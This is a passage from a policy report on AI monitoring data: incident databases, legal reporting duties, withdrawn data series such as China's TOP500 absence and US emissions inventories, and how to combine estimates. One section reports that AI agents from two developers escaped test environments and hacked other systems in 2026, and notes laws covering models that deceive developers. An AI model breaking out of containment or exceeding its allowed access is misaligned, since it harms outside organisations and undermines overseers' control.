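*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences across the 24 reports available in late 2025. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Few gave error rates or test results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

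The format is deliberately loose, which let a telecoms company and a chatbot developer fill in the same form. Bogen and colleagues heard that compiling a report helped organisations find gaps in their own procedures, which is a good reason for a company to take part. But a report is evidence of what a company says it does, so assessors need other evidence to confirm the practice.

The second version, launched on 28 May 2026, should make comparison easier. It distinguishes model developers from companies that only use AI and, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. But the ministry warns that some questions have changed, so comparing a company's 2026 answers with its 2025 answers will often be difficult.

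### How the OECD counts incidents

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which counts events reported in the news. It defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor counts incidents from news articles. Event Registry, a news platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out those that seem unrelated to harm, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The two models then classify the individual articles, and if the article labels disagree with the event's label,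 the most common article label replaces it. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the event's summary and compares it with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, to avoid counting the same event twice.

OpenAI's models sort the news, including news about OpenAI, and the OECD lists no step at which a person reviews an entry. There is no evidence that this favours the company, but having a person occasionally check a sample would take little effort.

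Long-running stories are a more likely source of error. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event. If a fatal crash in March is followed by news of a lawsuit in June and a verdict in November, AIM could record three entries unless its comparison of summaries identifies the overlap.

It is also hard to tell how many entries are wrong, because the OECD gives no error rates for the current method, which it introduced in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* gives them for the previous method, a classifier that searched English-language articles. In testing, 89% of the examples the classifier flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the real incidents.

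These results come from a test set in which 245 of the 339 examples, or 72%, were real incidents. In the daily news the proportion is closer to 1%. If 10 of 1,000 events are real incidents, a classifier that finds 90% of them records 9. If it also mislabels only 1% of the other 990, it adds about 10 false incidents, and more than half of the incidents it records are false. The OECD is relabelling its older entries with the new method, which should remove some false incidents from the earlier years but would not add incidents that the old classifier never collected.

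### The database behind the AI Index's figures

Stanford HAI takes its headline figures from a different source, the AI Incident Database (AIID). People submit cases, mostly from news reports, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved and group all reports about the same incident. By October 2025 the database had 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

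Stanford HAI prefers AIID because its records are reliable and stable. AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, while AIM recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Human review probably gives AIID fewer false entries than AIM, but it is slow, and editors keep adding incidents to past years, so the 2025 figure will probably grow. An assessment should therefore take every year's total from the same copy of the database, since a figure printed in an older AI Index may have changed.

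### Whether the rise is real

The number of recorded incidents depends on two things that nobody can observe separately:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that reaches the database

Suppose AI caused 1,000 harmful incidents in both 2024 and 2025. If AIID recorded 23.3% of them in 2024 and 36.2% in 2025, its count would rise from 233 to 362 without any increase in harm. The counts would be the same if incidents had doubled to 2,000 in 2025 and AIID had recorded 18.1% of them.

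The OECD has some evidence that press attention explains much of the growth. It says on AIM's website that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) called the rate stable while the number of incidents increased. By either account, incidents have not grown faster than AI news in general. But AI news also includes stories about product launches and share prices, and if these multiplied, they could hide a real rise in harm.

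*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, identifies an opposite bias in AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists lose interest in ordinary failures as AI becomes routine. According to the study, underreporting is probably by far the stronger effect. If so, harm may have grown faster than the number of recorded incidents.

A survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey can be used to check AIID's trend without relying on journalists. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at the organisations already having them. The survey supports AIID's trend only weakly, because it covers businesses (none in China) and many of AIID's cases harm individuals.

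An accident rate would be more useful than a count, but calculating one requires a measure of how much a system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses California's records of miles driven for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, it has to rely on the popularity of open-source tools on GitHub, a much weaker measure. The study also uses Google search data to adjust for public attention, and estimates how many recent incidents have yet to be reported. For chatbots, the obvious denominator would be the number of conversations, which only the companies know.

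### Languages and harms that the counts miss

A case enters a database only if somebody recognises that AI caused the harm, the database picks up a report of it, and the case fits the definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the biases at these three stages multiply. If each stage let through half the cases that reached it, one in eight would be counted.

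The study contrasts two examples. In the first, an American chatbot's shocking answer goes viral, the company issues a public statement, and the case very probably enters a database. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises residents of certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

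Harms that build up slowly are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. All its cases came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child's own account.

AIID leans towards English-language media. Its editors know this is a problem, especially for fraud. In a review of new cases, they explain that reporting in other languages is important because many scams exploit someone or something familiar in the victims' own country (AI Incident Database, 2026). AIM now covers several languages, but it still depends on what news outlets choose to report.

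The same bias distorts comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares incidents with the risks companies disclose to American investors and warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any of the listed companies it studied except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI and Google also have the most users and get the most press coverage, so an assessment could not conclude from these counts that their products are more dangerous than a rival's.

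### Reports required by law

Laws in the EU and California require developers to report incidents even if no journalist has noticed them. These reports could correct some of the bias in the news, but little of the reported information would be available for an assessment.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Companies then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises.

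These reports should contain far more detail than a news article. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the code called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs. Databases built from news articles mostly contain only enough detail to sort incidents into broad types.

California adopted SB 53 after the federal government rescinded its requirement to report large training runs. The law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers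 harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test.

Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Outsiders know almost nothing about these models, so the summaries may be the most valuable documents either regulator receives.

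| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the regulator | Serious incident reports, safety frameworks and full safety reports on models | Critical safety incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Published by developers | Summaries of the frameworks and model reports, where needed to address systemic risk | Safety frameworks, and a transparency report with each new model |
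| Confidentiality rule | Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets, security and investigations | Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the public records law |
| Who else may receive reports | Regulators in other countries that have a confidentiality agreement | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |

The EU's rule allows exchanges with foreign regulators, but neither the UN panel nor Bengio's team is a regulator. California's list of recipients includes no international bodies. A panel member who also worked for the AI Office could not share the reports with the panel either, because Article 78 requires the people who handle them to keep them confidential.

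Some of this secrecy is sensible, because attackers can use a root-cause analysis to repeat a break-in, and a company that expects to be sued over its own report will write as little as possible. But neither reason justifies withholding the number of reports a regulator received.

### The agents that got out of their test environments

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters attributes the news to disclosures by the two companies. Anthropic revealed its first three cases in July, after searching its own test transcripts.

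No government channel is known to have made these cases public earlier. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers a company's practices, so a company could have answered it in full without mentioning these cases. AIM and AIID depend mainly on news reports, which followed the companies' announcements. The regulators may have received confidential reports before July, but outsiders can't find out whether they did.

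Regulators may not have received any reports, because it is unclear whether the laws required them. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured nobody and fell short of catastrophic damage would be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The EU's code is broader and gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts the tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it no longer applied once an agent was inside another organisation's systems. The exemption would also be hard to claim for a model that customers were already using.

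By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations that could begin as early as December. Those investigations may show whether the duty to report applies to such tests.

Even under a clear duty to report, the number of incidents reported would depend on how hard each company looks for them. Both sets of deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic found its fourth case in August only because its staff were collecting transcripts for METR, and a developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes the same effect in misuse figures, where companies that invest more in detection find more violations. If a regulator published totals by company, the most careful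 developer could easily appear to have the worst record.

The escapes would also be hard to count from news reports. AIM could record three break-ins announced on the same day as a single event. Later articles about the investigations could add entries even though no agent had escaped again.

### What a regulator could pass on

A regulator could lawfully release more than an assessment gets now. Article 78 protects trade secrets and other sensitive information, but a yearly total for each type of harm would normally reveal no such information. The AI Office could also publish how many companies had a duty to report, how many reported nothing, and how long incidents typically went unnoticed. Those figures would help distinguish a safe year from one in which few companies looked for incidents.

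Anonymised summaries would be more informative. For example, the office could write that an agent in a security test had reached the internet through a configuration error and copied data from another organisation. It would leave out the company, the model, the date and the technical details that an attacker could use.

Reports are hard to keep anonymous when so few companies build frontier models. If the AI Office reported one cybersecurity breach in a quarter when newspapers had covered a break-in by one developer's agent, readers would know which company had filed the report. Statistical offices deal with small numbers by combining categories or publishing less often. The AI Office could do the same, but readers would then learn about new types of incident later.

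California will test this approach first. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the law defines these incidents narrowly, the first report may contain very few or none. An assessment that cited a count of zero without the definition would suggest that no agent had escaped in 2026. The law does not require a similar report on the summaries on internal use.

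Neither law generally stops a developer from also publishing its own incident report, with the exploitable details removed, on the day it sends the full version to the regulator.

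## Three data sources that were withdrawn

Governments and research centres can also stop supplying data. The US government required reports from AI developers before California and the EU began collecting them, but its requirement lasted less than 15 months. Chinese research centres stopped entering their largest machines in the main supercomputer ranking, and in 2025 the US government withheld its annual count of greenhouse gas emissions. The emissions case is the closest precedent for an AI stocktake because it happened within a system in which countries make pledges and report on them.

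### US reports on large training runs

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are general models powerful enough to pose serious security risks. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report planned and ongoing training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in tests designed to make it misbehave.

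The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold for training runs in about a month:

10²⁶ / (10²⁰ × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 33 days

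In October 2024 the Biden White House stated that companies had notified Commerce of their safety test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The notifications were confidential, so the public has only the White House's statement as evidence of them. In September 2024 Commerce had proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the rule was final. The quarterly reports never began. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the title of the rescinding order as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Trump's administration regarded Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation.

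xAI released Grok-3, probably the first model above the threshold, the month after the requirement ended. The requirement also covered ongoing training, so xAI should have reported the run while the order was still in force, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

An international assessment lost the chance of getting figures that had never been published. A yearly count of training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have revealed few secrets, and researchers could have checked Epoch AI's projections against it. The cluster reports could have been more useful, because the Commerce Department could have published totals for clusters in the United States from the owners' own reports, whereas Pilz and colleagues had to rely on what they found on the web.

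People who needed compute figures kept using Epoch AI's estimates. EU and California rules replaced part of the reporting requirement, but these reports are also largely confidential.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to a model before its public release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order explicitly rules out licensing. Officials may learn a good deal from early access about what a model can do, but access is voluntary, and it is a poor replacement for a record of training runs because it starts after training ends.

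### China's missing supercomputers

Since 1993 a group of computer scientists has published the TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, every June and November. An operator enters a machine by running Linpack, a standard test that solves a very large set of equations using 64-bit numbers, and submitting the result. Participation is voluntary. The Next Platform (2025) notes that, like China, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois refuses to submit.

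In November 2019 TOP500 listed 227 Chinese systems and 118 American ones. The American machines were more powerful on average, so the two countries were closer in total performance. The United States had 37.8% of the list's total and China had 31.9%. China's count has fallen in almost every edition since.

| List | Chinese systems | American systems | Chinese share of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 | 45% |
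| June 2022 | 173 | 126 | 35% |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 | 21% |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 | 13% |
| November 2025 | 40 | 171 | 8% |
| June 2026 | 31 | 161 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 | 4% |

China never announced that it was leaving the TOP500, so accounts of when it stopped submitting systems vary widely. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) says it stopped in 2017, which can't be right for the country as a whole, since the number of Chinese systems on the list grew until late 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* says China last submitted its fastest systems around 2021. That date fits best, because the new machines missing from the list date from about then. Smaller systems were still submitted for a while. In June 2022 a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post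 anonymously that the country's supercomputing institutes had "indefinitely halted" their submissions, but a geographer in the same article pointed out that some universities were still sending data.

The most likely reason is American trade policy. The US government had put Sunway's centre in Wuxi and the computer maker Sugon on its entity list, which restricts what American companies can sell to them. Publishing a record score on the TOP500 could have led to further sanctions. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500 and introduced the Linpack test, also blames geopolitical tensions. He told the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that before those tensions grew, a place in the top ten was "a trophy a country had to boast about".

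### Reading a machine's size from a scientific paper

Researchers knew about the missing machines because Chinese scientists kept publishing the work they did on them. Two systems, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, came to light largely through papers written for the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for supercomputing research. The winners in 2021 had simulated a quantum circuit on the new Sunway machine, using about 41.9 million processor cores. Its chips have 390 cores each, so the machine had at least 107,000 chips. Each chip can perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per second on 64-bit numbers:

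107,000 × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

This is a theoretical peak of 1.5 exaflops, where an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, but the TOP500 ranks machines by their results on the Linpack benchmark. Among the leaders of the June 2026 list, China's LineShine reached 80% of its peak and the American system Aurora reached 51%. If OceanLight's share was between those two, it would score from 0.8 to 1.2 exaflops. That would have placed it second on the June 2022 list, behind the American machine Frontier, at the lower end of the range, and first at the upper end. The papers are therefore enough to show that China had one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but not to determine its rank.

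Dongarra gave a similar account at the time. The organisers knew the machines existed and had read the research papers, but had received no test results, so the exact performance of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remained "a mystery". He also told Chik, in *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, that the missing machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys". Frontier became the first exascale computer on the list, although OceanLight had probably reached that speed a year earlier.

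This greatly reduced China's share of the list's total performance, to about 2% by mid-2025. If OceanLight and Tianhe-3 each scored 1 exaflop, adding them to the November 2025 list, which totals 14.99 exaflops, would raise a 2% share to about 14%.

A Chinese computing society's top-100 list also omits the country's exascale systems, according to insideHPC. Wherever Pilz and colleagues drew on the TOP500, their data shares its gap, though they also searched for Chinese machines separately.

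### The return of one machine

In June 2026 the Chinese system LineShine debuted on the TOP500 list in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its score as 2.198 exaflops, ahead of 1.809 for El Capitan in California. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the combined performance of all 500 systems rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops in the six months to June. LineShine alone accounts for 12% of the new total and is equivalent to 59% of the increase. Anyone using the list to track the world's supercomputing power would have seen unusually fast growth that half-year, much of it because one operator chose to submit its system.

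The LineShine entry alone doesn't mean that disclosure has resumed. LineShine uses Chinese-designed chips, and experts told Reuters that the result may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, Reuters, 2026). That would make the entry a case of selective disclosure, in which an operator publishes the results that suit it.

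The latest TOP500 list came out on 16 November 2026, with the same top ten as in June. According to TOP500 (2026), "no other big system from China was reported". China had 18 systems, the seventh most of any country, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), while the United States had 163. Only 27 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. China's count fell by 13, so Chinese machines made up about half of the 27 that were replaced. LineShine now provides about 93% of the total performance of the Chinese systems on the list. An assessment could therefore use the same list to rank China first by fastest system, seventh by number of systems, or a distant second by total performance.

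None of these rankings would be a good guide to AI. LineShine has no chips specialised for the less precise arithmetic that AI training uses. On a test that allows such arithmetic, it came fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's score. Large AI companies mostly don't enter their systems. The highest-placed commercial cloud system, Microsoft's Eagle, has 14,400 H100s, about a seventh of the cluster size that had to be reported under Biden's order.

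### The emissions inventory that the US did not submit

The 1992 UN climate treaty requires the United States and other rich countries to submit a yearly inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiles the American inventory, which covers every year since 1990 and breaks emissions down by source. The EPA posted a draft of the 2025 edition that January and took comments until March, according to ALL4's *2025 Annual U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory*. It then completed the report but did not publish it or send it to the UN.

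Chemnick (2025), in *Enviros release climate emissions data after EPA refused*, reported that this was the first time the United States had missed the obligation since the reporting rules took effect in the late 1990s. Chemnick describes the decision as part of a broader push by the Trump administration against climate programmes.

The figures themselves were missing for only a few weeks. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, requested the inventory under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government documents. EPA released it to the group, which posted it on 8 May 2025, according to the group's *EPA Releases U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory in Response to EDF FOIA Request* (2025). Researchers then had the official numbers for 1990 to 2023, in the same format and using the same methods as before.

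The group could publish the inventory but couldn't submit it on the country's behalf. Under the treaty, expert teams review the inventories that governments submit and can question a method or ask for a correction. Posting a document on a campaign group's website doesn't start that review, so the UN mainly lost the check on the numbers.

### The move to end reporting by factories and power plants

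A second withdrawal could do more lasting damage. EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large emitters, such as power plants, refineries and cement works, to report their emissions every year. In early 2025 the agency shut the reporting portal for over a month without explanation and then extended that year's deadline, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF Files Lawsuit Challenging Trump EPA’s Unlawful Delay of Climate Pollution Reporting* (2025). On 16 September 2025 EPA proposed to permanently end the requirement for 46 of the 47 categories of emitter, all except petroleum and gas, which it treats separately.

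The attorneys general of 23 states backed the proposal in their *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2025), and EPA presented it as a saving for business. About 8,200 organisations have to report, each at its own expense. The National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future* welcomes a delay that the association had requested.

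EPA granted that delay in February 2026. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the programme in place for now. EPA expected to address the remainder of the proposal in one or more later rules. Environmental groups challenged the delay in court on 23 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026).

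The programme's future was still unsettled in August, but by then part of the industry had begun to defend it. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America’s greenhouse gas data* (Otchere, 2026) describes oil and gas companies trying to weaken the rules on methane while saving the federal reporting system, because they rely on it. A company that has to prove its emissions to a customer or an investor benefits from a public record that others trust. AI developers have had less reason to defend a reporting system, except perhaps those that sell mainly to businesses.

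### Estimating emissions without the government's figures

Independent estimates existed before 2025, so nobody had to invent a substitute. Carbon dioxide from fuel is the easiest part to estimate, because every tonne of carbon that burns completely produces 44/12, or about 3.7, tonnes of carbon dioxide. Anyone who knows how much coal, oil and gas a country burned can calculate most of its emissions. The European Commission's research centre does this for every country in its EDGAR database, and the American research firm Rhodium Group publishes an early estimate of US emissions each January.

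These estimates don't require EPA to publish, but they still rely on the US government, whose energy department collects much of the fuel data. If that department stopped too, the calculation would lose its main input.

Other substitutes are closer to the withdrawn data. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies, estimates emissions from individual sites using satellite images and other data. It trained its power plant models partly on records that American plants file with EPA under a separate programme. If those records stopped, the models could still produce estimates, but the coalition would gradually lose the means to check them, especially as plants changed their equipment.

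The official inventory also depends on the facility reports. EPA uses them to estimate many industrial emissions that fuel statistics barely cover, such as gases that escape from chemical plants. If the reporting ends, the inventory would be less accurate than the one for 2023, even if a future administration resumed it and sent it to the UN on time.

### Which gaps were visible and what filled them

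| | US training-run reports | Chinese supercomputers | US emissions data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users saw | Nothing, since the reports were confidential | A full list with a shrinking Chinese share | A missed deadline |
| Substitute | Epoch AI's estimates | Scientific papers and separate searches | The official inventory from the information request, and estimates from fuel data |
| Did it rely on the withdrawn data? | No | The papers did not, but datasets built from existing lists may have | The inventory did, and some estimates did in part |

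The missing inventory was easy to notice because a named government had to submit a particular document by a particular date. The TOP500 creates no such expectation. It always lists 500 systems, so when a large machine is missing, a slower one takes the last place and the list looks complete. China's presence on the list also declined gradually, as old machines dropped off and few new ones replaced them. A real decline in its supercomputing would have looked much the same. Epoch AI handled its own discontinued supercomputer dataset better, because it at least put a notice at the top of the page.

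The training-run reports are harder to place because they were never a public series, so assessment writers had nothing to misread in January 2025. They can still be misled later by the substitute, Epoch AI's estimates, which look the same on a chart whether a developer published the inputs or an analyst inferred them. The rescission did not make these estimates worse, since they never used the confidential reports, but the end of voluntary disclosure did. For example, each year that leading developers publish nothing, Epoch AI's estimates from test scores depend more on older models and on open ones.

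The emissions inventory is also the only case in which outsiders recovered the original figures, because a public agency had already finished the document and the law let them request it. American information requests don't apply to Chinese research centres, and the Act's trade-secret exemption would probably have blocked a request for the developers' notifications to Commerce. If EPA ends the duty to file facility reports, many plants will stop compiling their emissions figures, and later requests or court rulings won't be able to recover data that was never recorded.

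## How an assessment could check its sources and fill gaps

The UN panel's leaders must write its rules of procedure themselves, and Oweke notes that they also have wide freedom over how it deals with outside bodies. They could therefore check their figures more strictly without asking governments for anything. Other checks depend on companies or regulators agreeing to help, and the strictest need legal powers that neither the panel nor Bengio's team has.

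### A record for each headline figure

A provenance record is a short entry listing where a figure came from, what it measures and how much of the real total the source covers. Here is one for the panel's figure on American computing power.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | 75% |
| What it measures | Share of AI supercomputer performance located in the United States, whoever uses it |
| Date measured | March 2025 |
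| Chain | Web searches and existing lists, then Pilz and colleagues, then the UN panel |
| Coverage | 10–20% of world capacity |
| Plausible range | 60–85%, a judgement that uses evidence from outside the sample |
| Company ties | Epoch AI does paid work for AI companies |
| Status of the source | Deprecated by April 2026 |

Anyone filling in the coverage row would have had to look up the number that the panel left out. For the last row, somebody would have had to check the dataset's web page again shortly before publication, and Epoch AI had posted its notice there. The range matters most when coverage is low, since the sample alone is consistent with any American share from 11% to 96%.

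The panel would need records for only twenty or thirty headline figures, not all 386 references, provided the executive summary also gives the coverage and date beside each figure.

### Why two estimates can be little better than one

Assessment writers often feel safer when two sources agree. How much safer they should feel depends on whether the sources make their mistakes independently.

Estimates of computing power tend to be wrong by a factor, so the natural way to combine two of them is the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor F, the uncertainty of the mean is:

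combined factor = F^√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For two independent estimates with F = 3, the combined factor is 3^0.71, or about 2.2. If ρ is 0.8, the combined factor is 3^0.95, or about 2.8, so the second estimate barely lowers the factor from 3.

More sources of the same kind don't help much either. For n estimates, the fraction under the root becomes (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

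| Correlation of errors | Two estimates | Ten estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Each source's error has a shared part, such as a wrong chip price that both sources took from the same analyst, and a separate part. Averaging the two estimates shrinks only the separate parts. If the sources are equally uncertain, ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part.

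Suppose one tracker estimates that a model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another estimates 4 × 10²⁵. Their geometric mean is 2.8 × 10²⁵. If the errors are independent, the range around it runs from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 6.2 × 10²⁵, which is entirely above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the lower end drops to the threshold.

Two trackers can also agree because they share errors. If "a factor of 3" means a 90% interval and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two independent estimates fall within a factor of 2 of each other only about 54% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, this rises to about 90%, even when both estimates are far from the truth. Trackers that share a source are therefore likely to agree closely, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

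An assessment's staff can get some idea of ρ, although they can't look it up. They can list each source's inputs and mark any that the sources share. They can look for an oddity that appears in both, such as national shares that add up to 101%, which strongly suggests that one source copied the other. They can also wait for a true figure, like the total Amazon published for its Trainium2 chips, and check whether the two trackers' estimates were both too high or both too low. If the staff still can't tell, the cautious choice is to treat the two as one source and keep the factor of 3.

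### How OPEC measures its members' oil output

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has dealt for decades with members that have reasons to misreport their oil production. The members agree on limits to how much they produce. Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018) explain in *OPEC Oil Production Data* that a government may report too much when it wants a higher quota, or too little when it has exceeded its current one. They work at a research centre in Riyadh and interviewed the organisations that make outside estimates of production.

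OPEC publishes two sets of production figures, one from its members and one from outside organisations it calls "secondary sources", according to Energy Voice. It averages the secondary sources' estimates to judge whether members keep to their quotas. In 2018 it used six sources, chosen to balance different types of organisation. They were Platts and Argus, which report oil prices; Energy Intelligence, a news agency; IHS Markit, a consultancy; and two official bodies, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

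All six worked in much the same way:

production ≈ exports + domestic use + change in stocks

Exports are easier to estimate than domestic use because nearly all the exported oil leaves by tanker. Saudi Arabia burns between 300,000 and 650,000 barrels a day in power stations, depending on the season, and publishes the exact amount two months late. Until then, the sources extrapolate from past years. If an unusually hot July pushed the amount up, all their estimates would probably be too low, and so would the average.

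Many of the sources also consult one another before they publish, and Mollet and Al Muhanna describe the result as "something of an echo chamber". Even so, their estimates in 2016 differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, nearly 5% of OPEC's total output. The interviews revealed no difference in method that would explain the gap, and without a verifiable figure nobody could tell which source was most accurate.

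Readers easily forget all this. BP's yearly statistical review, a standard reference, used OPEC's averages, and academic papers have cited those averages as if they were measurements.

### Why OPEC dropped some of its sources

OPEC's ministers voted in March 2022 to drop the IEA as a data source and added two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. Delegates told S&P Global (2022) that a bias against fossil fuels had tainted the agency's data. The IEA, which represents oil-consuming countries, had been pressing producers to pump more. The agency defended its analysis as rigorous.

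Argus Media's *Opec mulls removing IEA as secondary source* (2022) reported a complaint that the IEA had revised its figures for oil demand, although OPEC was using the agency's estimates of supply. Another complaint was that the IEA's numbers differed from those of other respected agencies. Removing a source for that reason is dangerous, because the remaining sources will agree better whether or not they are more accurate. S&P Global and Argus had an interest in the dispute they were reporting, since both were secondary sources that kept their places.

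In February 2025 a committee of OPEC+, which adds Russia and other allies to OPEC, replaced the EIA and Rystad as data sources with Kpler, OilX and ESAI. Reuters' *OPEC+ rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data* (2025) reports that an OPEC+ source denied any political motive and said the EIA had not been supplying the required information. President Trump had just called on OPEC to bring down prices, so outsiders may doubt the denial, but there is no direct evidence against it. The energy newsletter MEES reported that the decision was unanimous.

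Argus Media lists the eight sources that remained. None is an official agency, so the list no longer has its old balance of source types. S&P Global owns both Platts and IHS Markit, so it supplies two of the eight estimates in the average.

An AI assessment could copy OPEC's practice of naming several outside sources and averaging their figures. Unlike OPEC, it should not let the parties it measures choose the sources.

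### Keeping a series going when a source changes

Changing the sources can change an average even when the quantity being measured stays the same. Suppose five of six sources put OPEC's output at 29.0 million barrels a day and the sixth puts it at 29.6 million. The average is 29.1 million. Dropping the sixth source would lower the average by 100,000 barrels a day with no change in actual output.

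When a new source replaces an old one, the two should run side by side for at least a year. A hypothetical example is a tracker that closes a dataset on computing power and opens a broader one.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dataset | 8 | 10 | Closed |
| New dataset | Not started | 14 | 21 |
| Linked series | 8 | 10 | 15 |

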